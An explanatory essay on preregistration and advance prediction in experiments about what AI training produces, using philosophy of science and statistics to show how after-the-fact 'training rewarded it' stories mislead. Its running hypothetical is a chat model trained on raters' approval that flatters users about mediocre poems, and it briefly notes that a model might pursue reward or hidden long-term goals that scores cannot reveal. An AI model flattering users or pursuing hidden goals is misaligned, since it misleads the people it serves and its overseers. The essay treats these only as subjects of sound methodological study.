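# Preregistration and advance prediction in experiments on AI training outcomes

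## What is an after-the-fact story about training, and what does it mean to predict in advance?

Preregistration means recording, before a study produces results, what the researchers expect to find and how they will analyse the data, in a form that nobody can quietly change afterwards. Medical researchers and psychologists have used it for years. More recently, some researchers who train AI models have adopted it, along with peer review of papers before the experiments are run and surveys that collect forecasts before anyone sees the outcome. All three practices address the same problem. When a trained model shows a surprising trait, someone can give a convincing explanation of how training rewarded it, but the same person could have explained the opposite trait just as well.

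### What training does

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. It takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. A *training run* usually starts with random parameter values and adjusts them in many small steps. Because nobody sets the parameters by hand, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes AI assistants as "grown".

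Each training step measures the model's error with a number called the *loss*, which is high when the model predicts badly and low when it predicts well. If the model gave probability p to the word that actually came next, the usual loss for that word is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p shrinks. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, and changes them all slightly in those directions.

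*Pretraining* is the first phase of training, in which the model learns to continue documents such as books, news articles, computer code and forum conversations. A model that has only been pretrained is a *base model*. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as an assistant answering questions politely. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers instead of copying examples. A person or a program gives each answer a score, called the *reward*, and the algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

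A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model's parameters saved at some point in a training run, so that researchers can examine that version later. A *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. Comparing runs that differ only in their seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance. An *evaluation* is a test of the model, usually a set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers.

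People often say that training "selects" for a trait, meaning that parameter changes which lower the loss or raise the reward stay in the model, along with whatever behaviour they produce. The likeness to natural selection is loose, since gradient descent does not breed a population of models and discard the losers. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) finds a closer likeness inside a single network, where the random starting values supply a large pool of weight patterns (combinations of connected parameters that happen to do something) and training acts on that pool as selection acts on variation. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, states the principle in terms of behaviour, saying that we should expect an AI to have the cognitive patterns, including motivations, that lead to behaviour which causes those patterns to be selected.

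### Adaptive stories

An *adaptive story* is an explanation that a model has a trait because the trait was rewarded in training or lowered the training loss. Many such stories are presumably true, but they are too easy to come up with.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model by reinforcement learning, with human raters scoring its answers, and the model learns to flatter people by telling them their mediocre poems are marvellous. An observer might explain that people like praise, so the raters gave it higher scores and training selected flattery. If the same run had produced a blunt model that pointed out a poem's flaws, the observer could have explained that the raters were told to reward helpfulness and empty praise doesn't help anyone with a poem, so training selected plain speaking. If the model had landed somewhere in between, the observer could have called it a compromise between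 pleasing and helping. Each explanation sounds plausible, but they all appeal to the same raters and the same reward, and an observer who has all of them ready could not have said beforehand which model to expect.

Biologists have argued about this too. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) attacked the "adaptationist programme", the habit of dividing an organism into separate traits and explaining each as shaped by natural selection for a purpose. The title refers to St Mark's in Venice, where the central dome rests on rounded arches. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that this design leaves as a by-product, but the mosaics there fit them so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made for the pictures.

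Gould and Lewontin's best example is a study of bluebirds by the biologist David Barash. He put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice after. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy and, to some extent, their own mates. After the eggs were laid, they attacked the dummy less and nearly stopped attacking the females. Barash reasoned that a rival threatens a male's paternity only before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed to a more mundane possibility, that the males had seen the dummy before and recognized it as a fake. Barash could have tested this easily by showing a male the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid. Other researchers then repeated the work on a related species and found that males were not aggressive towards their mates at any stage. They kept the adaptive explanation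 and conjectured that replacement females were scarce in their species but plentiful in Barash's, so their males had to be more tolerant. They concluded that both results agreed with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin questioned the value of a theory that "cannot fail in careful study".

They objected to responding to the failure of one adaptive story only by looking for another, and to accepting a story just because it is plausible. They still accepted that selection was the most important mechanism of evolution, and they allowed that the particular stories they listed might all be right.

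Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work internally, makes the same complaint about machine learning. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, she argues that researchers who look only at the finished model, and ignore how it developed, will find it hard to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis. She adapted a biologist's dictum for Quanta Magazine (2025): "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". This is a reason to study the history of a training run, but it doesn't justify explaining everything by what the run rewarded. Researchers can study that history more easily than biologists can study the history of bluebirds, because they can keep the checkpoints, read the reward rule if a program computes it, and repeat the run if they can pay for it.

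### Where else a trait can come from

An adaptive story has rivals, and Gould and Lewontin's list of them transfers to training fairly well.

The trait may be a side effect of something else that training selected. Gould and Lewontin cite an analysis of mouse-breeding experiments in which selecting only for body size also changed brain size, in a regular proportion. In the invented case, raters might have rewarded warmth or mere length, and the compliments might have been a side effect. The reward alone doesn't show which trait was selected and which was a side effect. In *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* (2009), Stevan Harnad discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's attack on Darwinism. He grants that when one trait is useful and another merely accompanies it, selection doesn't distinguish them until the second becomes a disadvantage. Fodor had made much the same point about learning by reinforcement.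 Harnad rejects Fodor's conclusion that the theory of natural selection is wrong, and a more modest conclusion seems right for trained models too, namely that "training rewarded it" doesn't specify what was rewarded. In Redwood Research's account, several quite different motivations, including a wish for reward itself and some almost arbitrary long-term goal, would each produce behaviour that scores well, so a high score doesn't show which of them the model has.

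The trait may also be an inheritance from the pretraining data. Humans are poorly built for standing upright, as Gould and Lewontin remark, because so much of the body plan evolved for walking on four legs. A base model has learned to continue dialogues and stories of every sort, and plenty of the people in them flatter. It may therefore have flattered before any rater saw it. That flattery then went on to please the raters would not alter where it came from, just as a tyrannosaur may have found some use for its tiny front legs, though the use does not explain why they shrank. A checkpoint from before the reinforcement learning would help to settle the matter. (There is an awkwardness here. Imitating flatterers presumably lowered the loss during pretraining, so that even the inherited trait has an adaptive story one stage back. An adaptive story says something definite only if it names the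 phase of training and the loss or reward it has in mind.)

The trait may also have arisen by chance. In small populations, a gene can spread or vanish by luck alone, and even a helpful mutation is usually lost. Gould and Lewontin note that a new mutation with an advantage of size s has a probability of only about 2s of becoming established, so one with a one per cent advantage disappears about 98 times in 100. That formula shouldn't be used for gradient descent, but chance can still keep a rewarded trait from appearing, or produce a trait in one run that the reward did not favour. Repeating the run with other seeds is the obvious check, though it is expensive for a large model.

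### Hypotheses and analyses chosen after the fact

An adaptive story made up after seeing the model is a legitimate conjecture if it is presented as one. It becomes misleading when a paper presents it as the hypothesis the experiment was designed to test. The psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice in *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Mark Rubin opens *The Costs of HARKing* with the standard illustration of a Texan who shoots at a barn wall, paints targets around the holes and tells his friends that he is a good shot. In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021), Bell and Kampman write that HARKing in machine learning may consist of trying various ideas on a standard benchmark and publishing only the one that did best.

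Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. Kerr suspected that the harms outweigh the benefits but conceded that the question needed research and debate. Rubin argues that each of the twelve harms Kerr suggested is misconceived, not caused by HARKing, short of evidence, or correctable through peer review and public access to data and materials. Part of the disagreement is about whether it matters at all when a hypothesis was formed, which depends on why a successful prediction should count as evidence.

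Researchers can choose their analyses, as well as their hypotheses, after seeing the results. *Researcher degrees of freedom* are the defensible choices in design, analysis and reporting that a researcher can make after seeing the data. In a study of a trained model, they include which checkpoint to examine, which prompts to use, who or what scores the answers, and which runs to set aside as failures. The textbook chapter *Preregistration* gives an example in which five decisions, each with five justifiable options, produce 5⁵, or 3,125, ways to analyse one set of data.

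The main contribution of Gelman and Loken (2013), *The garden of forking paths*, is to show that the problem arises even if no one tries all 3,125. They write y for the data, φ for the set of analytic choices, and T for the test statistic that determines the verdict. Researchers who fix their choices in advance compute T(y; φ). Researchers who search for a positive result compute T(y; φ₁), T(y; φ₂) and so on, and report the best. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers instead carry out a single analysis whose details depend on what the data look like, T(y; φ(y)). These researchers sincerely say that they tried only one analysis. But with different data they would have done a different and equally reasonable one, and the standard calculation of how often chance would give a positive result ignores this.

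Gelman and Loken's made-up example is similar to that of the flattering and blunt models. The theory is that Democrats and Republicans do better or worse at math problems depending on whether the problems concern health care or the military. Researchers could fit this theory to an effect that appears only in men by saying that men are more ideological, or to one that appears only in women by saying that women are more sensitive to context.

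Changing a single analysis choice after seeing the result can double the rate of false alarms. Daniël Lakens gives an example from the psychologist David Bakan in his textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency*. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers commonly accept a finding when p is below 0.05. A two-sided test checks for a difference in either direction, while a one-sided test checks only one direction and halves the p-value if the difference lies that way. Suppose a researcher gets 0.08 from the two-sided test, decides that the one-sided test was appropriate all along, and reports 0.04. Someone who does this whenever p falls between 0.05 and 0.10 will raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of studies with no real effect, while claiming a rate of 5 per cent.

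Gelman and Loken add that forking paths matter much less when real differences are large, samples are big and measurement is precise. Testing a model on ten thousand prompts provides a big sample, but only for claims about that model. A claim about what a kind of training produces needs a sample of training runs, and researchers often have only one run.

*Exploratory* research searches data for hypotheses, while *confirmatory* research tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. In *The preregistration revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) draw the same distinction between postdiction and prediction, and complain that scientists accept it in principle but ignore it in practice. Researchers can do both kinds of work in a single study, provided that readers can tell which is which, but data that suggested a hypothesis cannot also test it. The observer's theory about raters and praise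 in the case of the flattering model therefore needs to be tested on another run or another model, where it could turn out to be wrong.

### Three ways to commit in advance

Here, *preregistration* means a dated, unalterable record of hypotheses, design and analysis plan, made before the researchers see the results. The record need not cover every decision, but it must let readers tell which decisions came before the results and which came after.

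A *registered report* is a paper that a journal or conference peer-reviews and accepts based on its plan, before the experiments are run. Because the journal or conference has agreed to publish whatever the outcome, researchers have less reason to look for a positive result, and a disappointing one is less likely to go unpublished. Reviewers can also point out flaws in the design in time to fix them, which Bell and Kampman think should appeal to people who pay for large amounts of computing.

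A *forecast survey* is a questionnaire that records what people expect a study to find before they see the result. Once people know an outcome, they tend to believe they had thought it likely all along, which psychologists call hindsight bias. An unexpected finding about a model can therefore seem obvious within a day of publication, and readers can check that impression against a written forecast. If the forecasters had no part in the study, their answers show what the field expected, which can differ a good deal from what the authors' own theory implied.

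Psychology adopted registration from medicine. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace the first registries to the 1960s, when medical researchers used them to help find participants for clinical trials. From the mid-1980s, researchers worried that trials were going unpublished because they had found no effect, and built registries to make those trials visible. Medical journal editors later refused to consider trials that had not been registered by the time the first patient enrolled. In psychology, Bakan wondered in 1966 whether researchers should mail themselves a letter naming their chosen test, so that the postmark would prove which one they had chosen. Psychologists began to act largely because of a 2011 paper in which Daryl Bem reported nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing the future. Critics blamed selective reporting and analyses chosen after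 the fact, and then noticed that ordinary psychology used much the same methods. According to Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, some of the first preregistered psychology studies appeared in 2012 on the Open Science Framework, a public online registry, and *Cortex* became the first psychology journal to accept registered reports in 2013.

Parapsychologists adopted preregistration long before machine learning researchers did. In 1974 Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology at Utrecht, proposed that editors promise, before a study began, to publish it, partly so that nobody could change the hypotheses to fit the outcome. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* roughly followed this plan from 1976 until the early 1990s. In 2021 Bell and Kampman cited several workshops at major machine learning conferences that had accepted only preregistered papers.

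## Why should a prediction count for more than an explanation made afterwards?

Suppose a research group theorizes that training a chat model on human raters' scores will make it flatter its users, because raters like praise. The group publishes this theory in March, before the training run. The run ends in May, and the model flatters its users. In June, a second group hears about the model and writes down the same theory. Most people feel that the first group has better support for its theory, but it is not obvious why, since the theory and the model are the same in both cases.

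In philosophy, *accommodation* means fitting a theory to results that are already known. *Predictivism* is the view that a result supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it.

### The argument that the date is irrelevant

According to the argument against predictivism, how strongly a result supports a theory depends on the theory's content, the result, and what else we know that is relevant. When someone thought of the theory changes neither the theory nor the result, and it seems otherwise irrelevant, so it makes no difference to the support.

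Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, lists Leibniz, Huygens, Peirce and Popper among those who thought that prediction counts for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes two opposing views. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes in 1921 called their peculiar virtue "altogether imaginary". Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some reason for it, drawn from earlier knowledge, whereas a hypothesis made up to fit the data may have nothing else in its favour. On his account, the earlier reason adds the weight, so a mere guess gains nothing from being made before the data are seen.

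Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right figure for it, yet physicists still regard it as strong support for the theory. This is a problem for the view that evidence counts for more if it is found after the theory is proposed. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, discusses a further difficulty, which he takes from the philosopher Alan Musgrave. Two scientists may arrive at the same theory, the first using a certain fact and the second not. If support depended on how a scientist reached the theory, the fact would support the theory as the second scientist proposed it but not as the first did, which both Musgrave and Worrall find absurd.

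Few philosophers now think the date of a prediction matters in itself. More hold *weak predictivism*, the view that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters. Its defenders can accept nearly all of the argument above, but they think the date is still relevant because it is evidence of how an author arrived at a theory, which we seldom know.

### What the date can reveal

Maher gives the example of a coin tossed 100 times. One man watches the first 99 tosses, reads back the results, which look random, and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another man writes down the same list of 100 results before anyone tosses the coin, and the first 99 turn out as he wrote. Nearly everyone would trust the second man's prediction for the hundredth toss and ignore the first man's. Maher's explanation is that the second man probably has a reliable method. The chance of guessing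 99 tosses correctly by luck is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, and reliable methods of predicting coin tosses, though rare, are presumably not that rare. The first man's list is no evidence that he has a reliable method, since anyone can read back results he has just seen.

Marc Lange altered the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. We then trust both men about equally, because we can see the pattern ourselves. Knowing whether a theory came before the results helps when we cannot tell from the theory alone whether its parts belong together.

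A prediction about training is usually much easier to get right by luck than a prediction of 99 coin tosses. If a model can turn out flattering, blunt or in between, a person guessing at random is right one time in three, so one success is weak evidence of a good method. Five successes in a row would be better evidence, since random guessing would produce them only once in 243 attempts, but readers would also need to see any failures. In *Preregistration and Predictivism*, Choi argues for registration because a group that publishes only its successes looks reliable whatever its method, while a registry gives a less distorted record of what the group predicted.

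### Fitting the noise

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain more specifically what can go wrong with a theory made to fit the data. Data contain noise, which is chance variation that will not recur. A theory with enough adjustable parts can *overfit*, meaning that it fits the noise as well as the pattern and then does worse on new data. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and usually misses most of ten scattered points, but a curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all of them and still be far off on an eleventh.

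Hitchcock and Sober rely on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who showed how to estimate a model's accuracy on new data by charging it for its adjustable parts:

score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parts, and a higher score is better. Suppose a straight line, which has two adjustable parts, has a log probability of −20, and a curve with seven has −17. The curve fits better, but its score is −17 − 7 = −24, while the line's is −20 − 2 = −22. We should therefore expect the line to predict better.

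Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists: Penny Predictor, who builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who has all the data before she begins. If both propose the same theory, or if we can calculate and compare the scores of their theories, Penny deserves no extra credit. If we know neither the theories nor how the two scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, but Annie's good fit is not evidence that she avoided overfitting. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when the method behind it fails to guard against overfitting, and they take no stand on how often real science resembles each case.

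Explanations of trained models are usually written in prose, so they have no count of adjustable parameters, k, to subtract as a penalty for flexibility. The author can change the assumptions about what the raters valued, which phase of training mattered and how much of the behaviour came from pretraining, and readers can't count those changes. Machine learning researchers already deal with this problem in their models by testing a fitted model on data they held back. Predicting the result of the next training run tests a researcher's theory in the same way.

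### Using a fact twice

Worrall asks "why on earth" it should matter whether the theory or the evidence came first. He thinks what matters is whether the evidence was used to construct the theory. His favourite example of a bad theory comes from Philip Gosse, a creationist who held that God made the earth a few thousand years ago with the fossils already in the rocks. This agrees perfectly with the fossil record, but only because Gosse consulted the record to find out what God had put there. Creationism in general doesn't specify what the rocks contain, so he had to take that detail from the fossils.

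In Worrall's terms, the fossils give *conditional* confirmation, because they support Gosse's version only for people who already accept creationism. *Unconditional* confirmation supports the general theory as well. Choi illustrates it with the discovery of Neptune. John Adams used Newton's theory to infer an unseen planet from irregularities in the motion of Uranus. The irregularities alone gave Newton's theory little support, since Adams had added the planet to account for them. When Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope, the observation supported Newton's theory itself. Worrall can also answer Musgrave's puzzle about the two routes. He asks whether anyone needed the fact to construct the theory, not whether a particular scientist had it in mind, and Einstein did not need Mercury's orbit to construct his theory.

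The June group's explanation works like Gosse's. Its general theory is that the reward shaped the model's manners, and the group infers what the raters liked from the model's flattery. Someone who already believes the theory may conclude that the raters liked praise, but a sceptic has no new reason to believe it. To persuade the sceptic, the group would need further evidence, such as the result of training a second copy of the same base model with new raters who mark flattery down.

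Still, a blanket ban on using a fact twice would forbid too much. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets. We draw many tickets with replacement, find that 30 per cent are black, and conclude that about 30 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black. The draws suggested this conclusion and also support it very well, because nobody doubts the background theory about drawing tickets. Steele and Werndl (2018), in *Model-selection theory*, reach a similar conclusion from a case in climate science and call the usual intuitions against double use "too crude".

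### Severe tests

Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, proposes a criterion that distinguishes the urn case from the fossil case. Data are good evidence for a hypothesis if they fit it well and probably would not have fit so well if it were false. A *severe test* is one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false.

She once believed that scientists should always state their hypotheses beforehand, but a dent in her car changed her mind. A search near the site of the accident found a car whose tail fin matched the dent. The police were sceptical, but they had its driver, Smith, return and back his car into hers. The fin fitted the dent perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. The dent had been used both to find Smith and as evidence that he was responsible, yet nobody would call that evidence weak.

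Mayo thinks the case against hypotheses built from the data relies on an ambiguity. People say that such a hypothesis will fit "no matter what". This may mean that it will fit whatever the data are, or that it will fit whether it is true or false, and only the second is damaging. For example, the calculated average of a school class's test scores will agree with the scores whatever they are, but a false claim about the average would not. Likewise, "this model flattered users on 62 per cent of our prompts" comes straight from the data and is fully reliable as a report about those prompts. The explanation "it flatters because the raters liked praise" is less reliable, because the author could have made such an explanation fit even if the raters had been indifferent to praise.

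Making a prediction in advance doesn't make a test severe either. A registered prediction that training will lower the loss will nearly always succeed, whatever theory its author holds. A successful test may also be severe for only part of a theory. On Mayo's account, the measurements of starlight bending near the sun severely tested one piece of general relativity and left the rest untested.

Hitchcock and Sober objected that Mayo uses one definition of severity for examples like the class average and another when researchers hunt through data for correlations. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, replied that the two are versions of a single idea. The hunting case allows an exact calculation whether or not that reply succeeds.

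### The cost of searching

Suppose that there is no real effect, and that a researcher tests for one at the 5 per cent level. The test has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing. If the researcher runs k independent tests, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 5 per cent for one test, 23 per cent for five, 40 per cent for ten and 64 per cent for twenty. Suppose a researcher measures twenty unrelated traits before and after fine-tuning a model, and the fine-tuning changed none of them. The researcher will probably still find an apparent change in at least one trait, and can then make up a reason why training would favour it. Tests that reuse the same answers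 are rarely independent, so the true chance of a false positive across them is usually lower, though still above 5 per cent.

*Preregistration and Transparency* points out that one of Daryl Bem's experiments on sensing the future tested whether people could foresee the position of five categories of picture, and that he emphasized the result for erotic pictures, for which p was 0.013. The usual correction for five tests is to divide the 0.05 threshold by five, which gives 0.01, so the result is no longer significant.

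The formula includes the number of tests but not when they were chosen, so twenty tests registered in advance are as likely to produce a false positive as twenty unregistered ones, unless the researcher lowers the threshold. A threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025, reduces the chance of at least one false positive to about 5 per cent. Registration helps because it lets the reader see that there were twenty tests rather than one.

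### What a definite theory risks and gains

The second calculation concerns the theory rather than the tests. Suppose two theories assign probabilities to the three possible outcomes for the chat model. A *pointed* theory assigns 0.9 to a flattering model and 0.05 to each of the other outcomes. An *even* theory assigns one third to each outcome. Suppose also that a reader thinks the two theories are equally likely before the run.

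After seeing the result, the reader can update these opinions with Bayes' rule. The reader multiplies each theory's earlier probability by the probability it gave to that result, then divides each product by their sum so that the new probabilities add up to 1. If the model flatters, the product is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the pointed theory and 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.167 for the even theory. The pointed theory's new probability is 0.45/0.617, or 73 per cent.

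| Outcome | Probability under the pointed theory | Probability under the even theory | Reader's probability for the pointed theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.90 | 0.33 | 73% |
| Blunt | 0.05 | 0.33 | 13% |
| In between | 0.05 | 0.33 | 13% |

The probability of the theory that makes a specific prediction rises from 50 to 73 per cent if it is right about the model and drops to 13 per cent if it is wrong. A theory that spreads its probability evenly across the possible outcomes makes no specific prediction that could fail, so it gains support only when a rival's more specific prediction turns out wrong.

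Keynes would remark that this calculation contains no date either. The date matters once an author has several pointed theories to choose from. Suppose there are three, that the raters liked praise, that they liked candour, and that they liked a balance. Each gives its own outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. The reader still gives the even theory a probability of one half, and divides the other half equally among these three. If the model flatters, the praise theory rises from 17 to 45 per cent, and the other two fall to 2.5 per cent each. Together the three still have 50 per cent, as they would if the model were blunt or in between. The result therefore provides only what Worrall calls conditional confirmation. It gives the reader grounds to prefer one of the three theories if any of them is true, but doesn't support the idea that the raters' tastes explain the model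 at all.

The praise story ends at 73 per cent in one calculation and 45 per cent in the other, on the same evidence, because the two calculations gave it different starting probabilities. Howson argued along these lines. A theory with a detail filled in must be less probable beforehand than the same theory with the detail left open. The March group named only praise, which showed that it had some reason to prefer that story, or at least was willing to be wrong about it. The June group may have had an equally good reason. If it can show, for example, that it had read the raters' instructions and derived the praise story from them alone, the reader should treat the two groups alike. Usually it cannot show this, so the reader has to allow for the stories it would have told about a different model.

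### What registration adds

In *The value of preregistration for psychological science*, Lakens (2019) builds on Mayo and argues that the value of preregistration depends on one's philosophy of science. In a draft of that paper, Lakens observes that researchers who only wanted to avoid bias could make a mental note of their plan and stick to it, but researchers write the plan down to convince other people. Preregistration lets others judge how severe a test was, but does not in itself make the study better or worse. Sometimes it shows everyone that a study was uninformative.

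To judge how severely a claim was tested, readers need to know which results would have counted against it. Lakens compares predicting that a dart will hit the bullseye with predicting that it will hit the board. Both predictions may come true, but only the first is impressive. If a registered plan describes every statistical test but never states what would count as failure, readers cannot tell which kind of prediction it makes.

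He also imagines researchers who register a straight-line relationship between two quantities, fail to find it, and report a curved one. A reviewer is not troubled by the switch, because her own unpublished data show the same curve. Then she compares the raw data with the registration and finds that the researchers stopped collecting data earlier than planned, and that only one of their eight ways of calculating the main measure gave the curve. She now thinks the claim was poorly tested. Both judgments were reasonable, and she could make the second because the plan had been registered.

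*The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* separates two things a preregistration can contain, together or alone, and they match the two calculations. A registered analysis plan limits the number of tests the researcher can try, which keeps false positives rare. A registered prediction shows how the researcher arrived at the hypothesis and prevents them from choosing among specific explanations after seeing the results.

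Choi argues that Lakens explains why registration is useful to a community of scientists, but not why that should bear on whether a claim is true. Choi would fill this gap with Helen Longino's view that observations become scientific only when the people who make them are open to correction by others. It may be enough to say, more modestly, that readers can't do either calculation without knowing how many tests or stories an author had available, and that registration gives them some of those numbers.

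The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterargument from Finnur Dellsén, who thinks that data are less likely to have been manipulated or made up if a theory was fitted to them afterwards than if it predicted them. A scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to obtain it, while one who fits a theory to existing data can leave the data unchanged. This concern applies to anyone who evaluates a model after registering a prediction about it, though other people can repeat the evaluation if they have access to the model.

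### Why adaptive stories are exposed

An adaptive story has three parts that its author can choose after seeing the results. The first is the trait, because a modern model has many measurable habits and someone who tests enough of them will probably find a spurious change in at least one. The second is the pressure that supposedly favored the trait, such as a preference among raters for praise, length, confidence or politeness. The third is whether training selected the trait directly. If no pressure suits the trait, the author can call it a side effect of another trait that training did select.

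Ten traits, four pressures and the choice of whether to call the trait a side effect give 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 rival explanations. If a reader divided a probability of one half evenly among them, each would start at about 0.6 per cent. The one that happened to fit the model would need far stronger evidence than a single training run to become likely.

A side effect is the hardest excuse to deal with, because side effects are real and a theory of training should allow for them. But a theory that allows for any side effect spreads its probability over every possible outcome, much like the even theory in the table. An author who wants to keep the excuse can name beforehand which traits should accompany the selected one, and accept that the theory has failed if other traits appear instead.

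## What must be fixed before a training run or an evaluation?

A determined author could find support in almost any model for the prediction that training on users' approval makes a model flatter users. The author can still choose which answers count as flattery, which other model to use for comparison, and how big a difference is big enough. A registration fixes these choices before anyone knows which ones would favour the claim.

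### Turning the claim into a measurement

A model that praises a good poem may be accurate rather than flattering, so researchers need an independent standard of quality. They could ask editors to score some poems beforehand, and count an answer as flattering when it rates a poem well above the editors' score. They could also count compliments, or test whether the model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. These measures might give different results for the same model, so the plan has to name one as the *primary outcome*, the result used to judge whether the prediction succeeded.

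Some claims allow a simpler measurement that doesn't require a grader to interpret the model's output. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) tested whether small language models keep a grammatical rule during training. They gave a model the words "Sue cried because" and marked the model correct if it gave "she" a higher probability than "he".

To support a claim that training selected a trait, the plan should also compare the trained models with the starting checkpoint and with models trained on another reward. Suppose that models trained on approval respond with flattery to 40 per cent of mediocre poems, and models trained on editors' scores do so for 20 per cent. The choice of reward evidently made a difference. But if the starting checkpoint already flattered 40 per cent of the time, the approval reward did not increase flattery, and the editors' reward reduced it.

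### Fixing the training run

The plan should identify the training data, the starting checkpoint and the *architecture*, which is the layout of the network. It should also cover the *hyperparameters*, the settings that researchers choose, such as the *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Researchers rarely know the best values in advance, but they can register the range they will search, the number of trials and the rule for picking a winner. That rule must not involve the trait being studied. If researchers try twenty learning rates and keep the one whose model flatters most, they have selected for the result they meant to test. Li and Sreedhar chose their learning rates in a registered search before the main runs and did not change them afterward.

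Every method in a comparison needs the same number of tuning trials. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) warn in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* that researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, which exaggerates its advantage.

The number of seeds matters because variation between seeds can be larger than the effect under study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed made more difference to a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model than any tested change of data or recipe. Some traits vary less across seeds than others. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the effect of an extra stage of training ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points on a grammar test across three seeds, but only from +1.7 to +1.9 points on a set of other tasks.

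Suppose researchers train eight pairs of models, in which the two members of a pair share a seed and differ only in their reward. If the reward makes no difference to flattery, each pair is equally likely to favour either side. The chance that at least seven of the eight pairs favour the approval reward is then

(8 + 1)/2⁸ = 9/256 ≈ 3.5 per cent

With only three pairs, there is a one in eight chance that all three would favor the predicted condition even if there were no real effect, so the researchers would have to rely on the size of the difference. Whatever number of seeds they choose, they should commit to not adding more after seeing a result. Li and Sreedhar registered this commitment, along with a rule that two of three seeds must show an effect.

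The plan must also specify which checkpoints count toward the result. One of Li and Sreedhar's models scored 0.94 on the pronoun rule at step 925 and almost zero by step 3,500, so an author free to choose the checkpoint could have reported either score. Li and Sreedhar used the average of the last tenth of each run's measurements.

### Fixing the evaluation

Once the models exist, researchers have to choose the prompts, the number of answers to each, and the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. They also need a rule for handling refusals and garbled answers. If another language model grades the answers, they should fix its version and instructions, and decide what to do when it refuses or when graders disagree. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recommends recording prompts word for word and identifying models exactly,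 as "gpt-4-0125-preview" rather than "GPT-4", because small changes in either can alter the results.

Too few prompts make the measurement noisy even if the model stays the same. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models on mathematics problems, using 20 seeds for the random choice of words. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds. One of the tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by about 3 points. For a model that flatters 30 per cent of the time, the typical sampling error is about 8 percentage points with 30 poems (√(0.3 × 0.7/30)) and about 2 points with 400.

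Vaccaro lists 31 researcher degrees of freedom in experiments on AI agents. The agents in her paper are mostly language models that take the place of human participants in economic games, moral dilemmas and similar tests. She sorts the degrees of freedom into seven groups: the choice of model, its tools and memory, the prompts, the experimental design, the processing of responses, the analysis, and the reporting. Many of the 31 have no counterpart in psychology. A psychologist can't, for example, turn off a participant's memory or ask the same person a question again as if for the first time.

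To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro ran a simulation on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Someone asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 miles will usually guess a greater length than someone asked about 500 miles. She combined nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 specifications. For each, she calculated an index that is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if estimates move towards the anchor.

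Studies of people usually find values between 0.3 and 0.6. Vaccaro's ranged from strongly negative to above 1. A negative value means that the estimates moved away from the anchor. A researcher could choose among the specifications to report that language models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor, or that they do the reverse. The researcher could even show the same effect in three models from different families and present this as a check on the finding.

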